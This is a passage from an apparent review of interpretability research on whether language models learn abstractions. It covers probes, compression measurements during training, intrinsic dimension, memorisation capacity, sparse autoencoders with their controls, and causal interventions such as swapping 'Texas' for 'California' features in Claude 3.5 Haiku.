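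Most of Llama's advantage came from assigning places to the right country. A predictor given only the country reaches 0.96 or more. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was just 0.36 for Llama, compared with 0.25 for the entity vectors and 0.07 for GloVe. When Barenholtz held out entire continents, every method did worse than guessing the average position. We would expect a coarse map like this from Karkada and colleagues' theory, because the largest eigenvalues belong to the patterns that vary most slowly with distance.

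A map that a probe can decode from word embeddings isn't evidence of elaborate reasoning, but these results don't rule out that Llama has something more. The entity vectors match Pythia's $R^2$, but their median error is twice as large. They are also already matched to the right article, whereas a language model has to work that out from the name. Barenholtz claims only that successful decoding can't distinguish a world model from word associations, not that language models lack world models.

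### What pairs of words leave out

Pair statistics can't explain how a network uses context to choose between a word's meanings. "May" is both a month and a verb, and a word embedding has to give both uses the same vector, which lies off the circle. Karkada and colleagues found the same distortion in Gemma when the prompt was just the name of a month, and it persisted through all the layers. When the prompt began "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer and "May" moved into its place on the circle, so the network had used the sentence to choose the right meaning.

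Word order is also missing, so a table of pairs can't settle which noun in "The key to the cabinets" determines the verb.

The statistics also don't determine how a model calculates with months. Llama-3.1-8B apparently answers "what is six months after August?" by ordinary base-10 addition, rather than by going halfway round a circle of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found circles for the months in the model's activations at the word "August". But at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, the answer began to emerge by layer 18, while the paper's probes couldn't reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25.

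## Does training compress a model's representations?

Training may lead a model to drop details it doesn't need from its activations, even though good prediction doesn't require it to discard anything. If so, researchers could look for abstraction across a whole network without choosing a concept in advance. The evidence is mixed. In some well-trained models, the activations come to reveal less about the exact words, but the middle layers also come to vary in more ways. Neither trend identifies a particular abstraction.

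### The information bottleneck

In 2000, Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a formal account of what a representation should keep. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the thing to predict and $Z$ the internal representation. The best $Z$ minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where $\beta$ sets how much a bit of useful information is worth. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, call $I(X;Z)$ the complexity of the representation and $I(Y;Z)$ its expressivity.

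Suppose the subject is "key", "keys", "man" or "men", each equally likely, and the model has to predict whether "is" or "are" follows.

| What the representation keeps | Complexity (bits) | Expressivity (bits) | Score at β = 2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact word | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only singular or plural | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Only key or man | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping only the number wins whenever $\beta$ is above 1. Below 1, useful information isn't worth its cost, and the best representation keeps nothing.

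Tishby and Zaslavsky applied this idea to deep networks in 2015. They predicted that a network would first gain information about the right answers and then, in a longer second phase, discard irrelevant information about the inputs. The second phase was supposed to explain why networks generalise. Two years later, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in small networks. As Conklin and colleagues recount, Saxe and others then found that a network's compression could depend on the nonlinear function its units used, and Goldfeld and others found that networks could generalise without compression.

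The answer depends partly on how researchers measure compression. A network usually gives different inputs at least slightly different activations, so an observer with unlimited precision could recover the input and would find no compression. Compression appears only when researchers treat nearby activations as the same, and the amount depends on how they do this.

### Expansion and compression in OLMo2

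Conklin and colleagues used a method that takes little enough compute to run on large models. They scale each activation vector to length 1 and compare it with 100 random points on a sphere. They then divide a total weight of 1 among the points, giving more to the closer ones. Averaging these weights over all the tokens in a text gives a distribution over the 100 points, whose entropy is $H(Z)$. Averaging them over the occurrences of a single token gives a distribution for that token, and the mean entropy of these distributions, weighted by how often each token occurs, is $H(Z \mid X)$. The complexity is $H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$, averaged over the layers. It is higher when the activations for a word such as "cabinet" stay close together wherever the word occurs than when they spread out according to context. For expressivity, Conklin and colleagues group the same activations by the token that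 follows.

They applied this to 10,000 samples of web text at many points in the training of OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers publish intermediate versions. Expressivity rose at first. Then, as the loss began to level off, complexity slowly fell while expressivity held steady, and this compression took up most of training. By the end, the activations at a word contained less information about which word it was, but no less about what came next. We would expect this if the model were replacing words with more abstract variables.

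When the labels were three or four tokens long instead of one, complexity and expressivity both fell. Conklin and colleagues suggest that earlier and later stretches of text are so alike at this scale that a model can't compress one without also compressing the other.

The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo2 also followed the two phases. The one-billion-weight version expanded but then oscillated and drifted away from the ideal ratio of expressivity to complexity, and SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, didn't approach it either. Size alone doesn't explain which models compress, because Pythia 1.4B compressed while Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training. Both Pythia models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with four trillion for the small OLMo2. Conklin and colleagues infer that the size a model needs depends on how much text it has to compress, and that the larger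 Pythia is undertrained.

They also compared 47 open models on six benchmarks. Models with lower complexity tended to score higher (a correlation of −0.38), while expressivity alone had no detectable correlation with scores (0.08). The ratio of expressivity to complexity had a stronger correlation (0.52). It predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge, but not in following instructions. The average score correlated more strongly (0.76) with how much information the activations contained about which of two answers people preferred.

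### How close to optimal?

Conklin and colleagues conclude that models approach an optimal compression of their training data. They judge optimality by comparing each model with the line where expressivity equals complexity. The evidence that complexity falls is stronger than the evidence that the compression is near optimal.

Ideally, $X$ would be all the preceding text, but most long contexts occur only once, so the labels cover at most the last four tokens. In "The keys to the old cabinet", the last four are "to the old cabinet", so complexity leaves out what the activations retain about "keys", while expressivity still includes how much "keys" helps predict "are". A representation that depends only on $X$ can't reveal more about $Y$ than about $X$, but these activations also depend on earlier text, so the line is not a guaranteed limit. Some four-token estimates crossed it, which Conklin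 and colleagues attribute to sparse data.

Even with complete contexts, the line is looser than the true bound, as they acknowledge. If writers in the four-noun example chose the wrong verb form 10% of the time, a representation of number alone would still use one bit but would provide only 0.53 bits of information about the verb. It would fall well short of the line even though it discarded everything irrelevant. Computing the true bound for real language is intractable.

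Sparse data can also make a model appear closer to the line. If every label occurred once in the sample, complexity and expressivity would be equal whatever the model had learned, because both calculations would use the same individual activations. This may partly explain why models look closer to optimal when the labels are longer. Sparse data can't by itself explain the changes during training, because Conklin and colleagues used the same sample throughout. They also found the same two phases with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other datasets.

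A probe might still identify the word from a layer whose measured complexity has fallen. The method uses 100 points, so it can measure at most 6.6 bits per layer and misses finer differences that could identify the word.

Better data or newer training methods could improve both compression and benchmark scores, which would explain why the two correlate. Conklin and colleagues didn't change a model's compression to test whether its scores changed. Two models with identical complexity and expressivity could also keep entirely different variables, so these measurements can't establish that a model has a variable for grammatical number.

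### Middle layers that expand

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that the layers with the most abstract content have the most complex geometry. This is the opposite of what we would expect if abstraction simply meant discarding information. They measured complexity by intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which activations vary locally. For example, a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even when it is crumpled in three-dimensional space.

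They estimate the number of dimensions, $d$, from the distances between neighbouring points. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going $2^{1/d}$ times as far. That is twice as far on a line, 1.41 times as far on a sheet and 1.014 times as far in 50 dimensions. Measuring these ratios around many points therefore gives an estimate of $d$.

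Cheng and colleagues fed 20-token passages to five models with 6.5 to 8 billion weights and 32 layers each. The activations had intrinsic dimensions in the tens, although each vector contains 4,096 numbers. In four models, the dimension peaked roughly between layers 6 and 20, and in the fifth, OPT, between layers 17 and 23. When the researchers shuffled the words, the dimension stayed low in every layer, so the peak isn't just a response to varied input. Untrained models had no peak. In Pythia, the peak emerged during training, as the dimension grew in every layer.

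At the peak, probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or detecting whether it contained a particular word. They were at or near their best accuracy in detecting swapped neighbouring words, a word that didn't fit the meaning, or clauses in an implausible order. Information about particular words partly returned in later layers, probably because the model was preparing to produce a word. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better (a correlation of 0.65 between the onset and the loss), but this result comes from only five models and three collections of text.

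*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, 2026) later compared these layers with the human brain, using brain scans of people listening to podcasts. It fitted linear maps from each layer's activations to the brain's responses. The layers that matched the brain best were 40% to 70% of the way through the language models, whereas the last layer was always best at predicting the next token. Across the language models' layers, the match to brain scans had a correlation of 0.88 with intrinsic dimension and −0.63 with next-token loss, so layers with lower loss also tended to match the brain better, but the relationship was weaker.

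High dimension alone doesn't produce the match with brain scans. Random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' best layers reached a correlation of only about 0.04 with the scans, while those layers reached over 0.1. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language. A peak in dimension is therefore limited evidence of abstraction, because it indicates that there are many features but not what they are.

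### How can both be true?

The two lines of research compare different things. Cheng and colleagues compare layers within a trained model, while Conklin and colleagues average over the layers and follow the result through training. They also measure different quantities. The total variety of the activations splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

If $X$ is the current token, $I(X;Z)$ is the variety in the activations $Z$ that comes from differences between tokens, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the variety among occurrences of the same token. A model can reduce the first while increasing the second. At "cabinet", for example, its activations might carry less information about the word itself but more about the number of the subject, the topic and the tone of the passage. Abstraction may well involve both changes, since grouping words together discards detail, while keeping track of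 many groupings requires many dimensions.

This doesn't remove all the tension, because another measure of dimension falls late in training. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked effective rank, which depends on how evenly the activations' variance is spread over directions. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along direction $i$,

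$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr).$$

Four directions have an effective rank of 4 if their shares are equal, and 3.4 if their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. In OLMo2 and Pythia models, effective rank collapsed at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank. It followed this pattern even in models with fewer than a billion weights, unlike complexity in Conklin and colleagues' measurements. The phases also appeared in the intermediate layers, so the choice of layer can't explain why intrinsic dimension grew in Pythia while effective rank shrank.

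The two measures can diverge because a cloud of points can stretch along a few directions while varying slightly in many others. Effective rank would then fall, but intrinsic dimension may not. The slight variations matter for the model's performance. When Li and colleagues removed the 50 strongest directions from OLMo2 7B's activations, its accuracy on science questions stayed at 97%, but when they kept only those 50, it fell to 31%. So the late "compression" doesn't concentrate the model's knowledge in a few dominant directions.

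Li and colleagues also found that, during the expansion, Pythia's predictions grew closer to the frequencies of short word sequences in its training text. The match was closest near the end of that phase, while accuracy on factual questions improved mainly during the later contraction. This timing is consistent with the model relying first on short word sequences and later on longer context, but it doesn't establish that the change in geometry caused the improvement in accuracy.

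### When does a model run out of memory?

A finite number of weights can store only a limited amount of information, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured that limit. This required separating memorised text from text that a model predicts because it has learned something general. For example, a model that can do arithmetic can give a short code to a sentence containing the digits of $2^{100}$ without having memorised them.

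Their solution compares the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands in for general knowledge of the source. The number of bits memorised about a text $x$ is approximately

$$-\log_2 p(x \mid \theta) + \log_2 \max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\, p(x \mid \theta)\}.$$

If a passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 70 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it.

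Random tokens contain no general patterns to learn, so Morris and colleagues used them to measure how much a model can memorise. Models with 100,000 to 20 million weights memorised more as the training set grew, until they levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 binary digits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The figure isn't universal, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that had to memorise random labels.

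When trained on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Once the training set exceeded that capacity, they memorised less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues suggest this happens because a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages.

If 3.6 bits per weight also holds for larger models, a model with seven billion weights can store about 25 billion bits. Zhong and colleagues measured a code length of 3.7 bits per token for stories. At that rate, four trillion tokens of training text come to about 15 trillion bits, nearly 600 times what the model can store, so it would have to generalise over most of the text. However, the small models trained on the same passages many times, whereas large models often train on each passage only once, so the large models may never go through a distinct phase in which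 their storage capacity fills up.

Generalising need not involve abstractions, though. Under this definition, much of what a table of common word sequences records would count as general knowledge.

### Do models group words as people do?

One way to study what models learn is to compare their categories with human ones. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) does this using psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people rated how typical 1,049 items in 34 categories were of their category. For example, people rated a robin as a typical bird and a bat as an atypical one.

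Shani and colleagues clustered more than 40 models' vectors for these items and compared the clusters with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' best layers averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe also did about as well as modern language models, so these broad categories apparently require little more than co-occurrence statistics.

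Agreement about typicality was much weaker. The researchers measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category name and compared this with the human ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, though a model might represent typicality in a way that this distance misses. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less well than the input vectors did, so sorting items into groups seems to conflict with preserving differences within a group.

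Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress more aggressively than people. They score a set of clusters $C$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the model's vector for item $i$ and $\bar e_c$ is the average vector of cluster $c$. The first term is the information that an item's cluster gives about which item it is, and the second is the spread within clusters. The models' clusters always scored better (lower) than the human categories. But the spread is measured in the model's own space, and the clustering method, k-means, works by reducing exactly this spread. Human categories could hardly have won, so the result says little about how efficiently people organise concepts. Nor did a better score go with better performance on a general knowledge benchmark, whereas Conklin and colleagues' ratio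 did predict benchmark results. "Efficient compression" evidently means different things in the two studies.

Their most useful result about training comes from 57 intermediate versions of OLMo-7B, an earlier model than OLMo2. Agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. It then improved only gradually, while the layer with the best agreement moved from 29 to 23. At least in this model, broad categories formed mostly during the early, rapid phase of learning, so a long period of later compression can't have created them.

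## Can abstractions be read out of a trained model?

Measurements of a whole network can't identify particular variables in it, so researchers use either a probe, which tests for a concept they chose in advance, or a sparse autoencoder, which finds features without labels. Both tools recover a great deal from trained language models, including syntax trees and features for plural nouns. But their results need careful controls, because a probe can do well by memorising words, and sparse autoencoders can score almost as well on some standard tests when the network, or part of the autoencoder, is random rather than trained.

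### A probe for syntax trees

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet rusted", both "The" and "cabinet" depend on "keys", which depends on "rusted". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Keys" is one link from "rusted" and "cabinet" is two, even though "cabinet" comes right before the verb.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for these distances in activations. Their structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps each word's activation vector $h$ into a smaller space, where the distance between words $u$ and $v$ is

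$$d_B(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2 .$$

Squaring the distances matters because many trees don't fit into ordinary space without it. "The", "cabinet" and "rusted" are each one link from "keys" and two links from each other. With ordinary distances, "keys" would have to lie halfway between every two of them, which is impossible for three separate points. With squared distances, each word can lie one unit from "keys" along its own perpendicular axis, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between any two of them is 1 + 1 = 2.

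The probe learns from sentences with known trees. If $d_T$ is the distance in the tree, training looks for the matrix that minimises the average of

$$\lvert d_T(u,v) - d_B(u,v) \rvert$$

over pairs of words, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this method, with a separate 64-row matrix for each layer. To recover a tree for a new sentence, an algorithm joins up the words using the shortest predicted distances, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) explains.

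*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) reports that Hewitt and Manning recovered syntax trees from two early language models, ELMo and BERT, better than from baselines that encoded only the words. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a later finding by other researchers that a single matrix could recover the distances between words in such trees, in many languages, from a multilingual version of BERT. This is grouping across wordings on a large scale, since sentences in different languages need not share any words.

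Results for newer models are more mixed. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) tested two probes of this kind under controlled conditions. The probes beat a baseline that used only the distance between words in the sentence, but they got worse as related words moved further apart and trees grew deeper. Intervening nouns could also cause errors, as "cabinet" might in the example above. The probes are therefore least reliable on the sentences where a tree would help most with prediction. These errors could come from the probe or the model.

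### Did the probe learn the labels itself?

A probe has its own weights and trains on labelled examples, so it may learn the labelling itself instead of finding it in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech at random and used the same label wherever the word appeared, so "keys" might always be an adverb. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

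Their results for the first layer of ELMo show how much this can change the interpretation of a high score.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify the real parts of speech equally well, but the largest does nearly as well on meaningless labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with any label that depends on the word.

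A weakness of the control task is that success on it isn't due to the probe alone, because the random label depends only on the word, and activations usually reveal the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection after testing a probe of a different design, which got 74% of the random labels right. Ranked by selectivity, it would have been the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated that it was the least able to learn the task by itself.

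Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replied to the original problem by measuring how cheaply a probe can extract the labels. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the activations, while only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, and so on. With $K$ possible labels, the total code length is

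$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\bigr),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words makes many costly errors before it becomes accurate, so its code is long even if its final accuracy is high. This applies the minimum description length principle to the labels instead of the text.

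On ELMo's first layer, encoding the labels of 950,000 words took 96 kilobits when the labels were real parts of speech and 515 when they were random. The code for the random labels was more than five times as long, although the probe's accuracy on them was less than six points lower (91.9% against 97.5%). At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3% against 93.7%), yet the real ones still had the shorter code. Code length also stayed fairly stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy would have suggested different conclusions depending on the design.

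The right control depends on which shortcut could raise a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Earlier activations succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

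### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and few are active at a time.

The autoencoder first converts an activation vector $x$ into a long list of feature strengths, then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

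$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, which leaves most features inactive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Some newer versions fix the number of active features instead. A typical autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B represents activation vectors of 2,304 numbers using 73,728 features, of which perhaps 160 are active at once.

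No term in the loss refers to meaning, so researchers have to work out what a feature responds to by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. When there are tens of thousands of features, they usually have a language model describe each one, then check how well the description predicts which other passages activate the feature.

Many features look like abstractions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found one feature in Pythia-160M that responds to plural nouns and another that responds specifically to plural subjects, such as "teachers" in "The teachers near the desk are". Other features mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk", where the model has to return to the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov found similar features for number in a smaller Pythia model, so these features aren't peculiar to one autoencoder.

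### When features appear during training

Ge and colleagues also traced when such features form. They used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that processes activations from many stages of training together. Each feature has a single strength for a given token but a separate direction vector for each stage. If a feature doesn't yet exist at some stage, the sparsity penalty shrinks its vector there almost to zero, so the vector's length tracks the feature's development. As a check, the researchers trained linear probes to detect the features at each stage. Probe errors fell as the vectors grew, with an average correlation of −0.87.

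They applied this to 32 stages of two Pythia models, from before training to the final step, 143,000. Some features existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. Most features also changed direction around that step, with the new direction nearly at right angles to the old one. Once formed, features tended to last.

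Before then, the loss had already dropped quickly. The models' predictions had come to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and the loss was close to the lowest that those frequencies allow. Ge and colleagues infer that models learn simple statistics in one phase and features in a later one. We would expect this order if models exploit the simplest redundancy first and form abstractions when it can't reduce the loss much further, though the timing alone doesn't establish that one caused the other.

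More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation between peak time and complexity, as rated by another language model, was only 0.31 across 100 features. The order was clearer in specific cases. Features that depend on the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features that help continue a sequence that is repeating from earlier in the text appeared mostly after step 10,000. In the agreement sentences, features for plural nouns formed before features for the phrases that separate a subject from its verb.

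*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found a similar progression from words to groups of words. An early Pythia feature detected the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", while later features responded to whole classes, such as nouns formed from verbs. Features kept developing after accuracy on the task had levelled off. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, also report that features in several subject areas appear at clear thresholds of training time and model size.

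### Would a random network look the same?

The features that Ge and colleagues found in untrained weights raise the question of whether such features are abstractions, because a network that has learned nothing shouldn't contain any. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights. They had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the descriptions.

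In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across the layers. The scores fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at every token, so the method can give low scores. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

A random network can do this well because it still gives the same word similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature that is accurately described as "responds to the word *keys*". That feature doesn't meet the criteria for an abstraction because it doesn't group different wordings.

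Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens, which is higher when the activity is spread more widely. A feature that responds only to "keys" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight plural nouns has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in random ones it was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. High entropy alone isn't enough to show learning, because the noise inputs produced it too. A feature that responds to many tokens and has an accurate description is much better evidence of learning than a feature with only one of these properties.

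They also mention a study of chess models, in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They think language may be a special case because words are sparse, meaningful units even before a network processes them. On this view, the autoencoder describes a random network correctly, but a good description does not prove that the network learned something.

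### Is there one correct list of features?

Even in a trained model, the features an autoencoder finds depend on its size. A general feature in a small autoencoder often splits into several specific features in a larger one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

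An autoencoder with 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in one with 768, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". The smaller autoencoder's set of features was therefore incomplete. Many of the larger one's other features covered much the same information as the smaller one's, but in a different form.

Larger autoencoders also combine features, because doing so can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. If the autoencoder describes a blue square with both features, the penalty is the sum of their strengths, 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature needs a strength of only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, though it adds no information. With three colours and three shapes, a large autoencoder might learn nine combinations instead of the six simple features. The plural-subject feature in Pythia could conceivably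 be a combination of this kind.

Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first to break such combinations into parts. It represented the 49,152 features using an average of four parts each, from a list of 2,304. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others, including words starting with a capital E. The parts accounted for 55% of the variance in the feature directions. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

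It makes little sense to ask how many features a model has for grammatical number, because the answer depends partly on the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct list of features exists. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful and recommend choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. On Gemma-2-2B, the best scores for these partly random autoencoders were close to those for fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the accuracy of feature descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying a concept such as sentiment from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features.

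These comparisons are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the closest matches generally came from a version that could still learn its directions to some extent. Each direction could move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. That allows a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, also trained freely in this version. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variance the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. When they fixed the encoder's directions instead, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

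Their test with artificial activations is harder to dispute, because they knew the true features. They combined 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If this holds for language models, an autoencoder could easily miss an abstraction that matters only in rare sentences, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

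More demanding tests separate trained autoencoders from random ones better. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the gap in identifying concepts widens to between 3.0% and 7.9% of the trained score when a classifier can use five features instead of one. Autoencoders with fixed random directions are also much worse at controlling how a model works out which of two people in a sentence received something. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". But classifiers built on autoencoder features are less accurate, on average, than ordinary linear probes, according to the review, so a simple probe is usually the better detector where labels exist.

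### What does readability establish?

If a probe passes a suitable control, or a feature responds to a concept across many wordings, that is good evidence that the model's activations group those wordings in an accessible form. Such a grouping meets two of the three criteria for an abstraction. The evidence doesn't show that the model computed the grouping from context, since probes can also decode coordinates from plain word embeddings. It also doesn't show that the researchers' category is the one that best describes the model.

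Reading a variable out of a model doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on it, which is the third criterion. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared syntax probes with tests of grammatical behaviour in 32 open models. The probe results didn't predict how well the models did on those tests across a range of English constructions. Some models may carry syntactic information that they don't use, or they may handle these constructions with variables that don't resemble a linguist's trees. A readout can't distinguish between these explanations.

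## Does the model use the abstractions that can be read out?

Language models use at least some of the variables that researchers can read out of them. For example, when researchers replaced a model's internal variable for "Texas" with one for "California", its answer to a question about a state capital changed from Austin to Sacramento. But such experiments succeed on only some prompts, and even a perfect result wouldn't show that researchers have found the one correct description of how the network works.

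### What an intervention compares

The simplest intervention is to remove a feature and see what changes. For example, when Solinsky and Pakhomov deleted plural features, they got singular verbs. Removal is an imprecise test, because damage to a network can spoil its output for many reasons. A more precise test is to replace one value of a variable with another and check whether the model gives the answer that the new value implies.

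The standard form of this test is the interchange intervention. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm, such as "work out whether the subject is singular or plural, then choose the matching verb". The network processes "The keys to the cabinet" and, separately, "The man in the park". The researcher copies the activations that supposedly encode the subject's number from the second run into the first before the network finishes. The algorithm would choose "is" after the same replacement, so if the hypothesis is right, the network should too, even though its text still begins "The keys". Copying from "The men in the park" instead should not change the verb, because both subjects are plural.

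*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of test cases in which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the same replacement. The algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network when every replacement has the same effect on both.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

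To find possible steps, the researchers built a more readable copy of the model. They trained a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to replace Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features. They reused the original's attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. They then traced how strongly each active feature contributed to other features and to the answer, and discarded the minor contributions to produce what they call an attribution graph.

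They labelled the features and grouped similar ones by hand. One group represented Texas, which the prompt never mentions. In the graph, the "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" group, which helped activate features for saying "Austin". The word "capital" activated a separate group for naming a capital, which also contributed to "Austin". They also found a shortcut alongside these two steps.

An attribution graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

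For the swap, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the corresponding "California" features. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Some swaps to places that aren't US states also worked, but required a stronger intervention.

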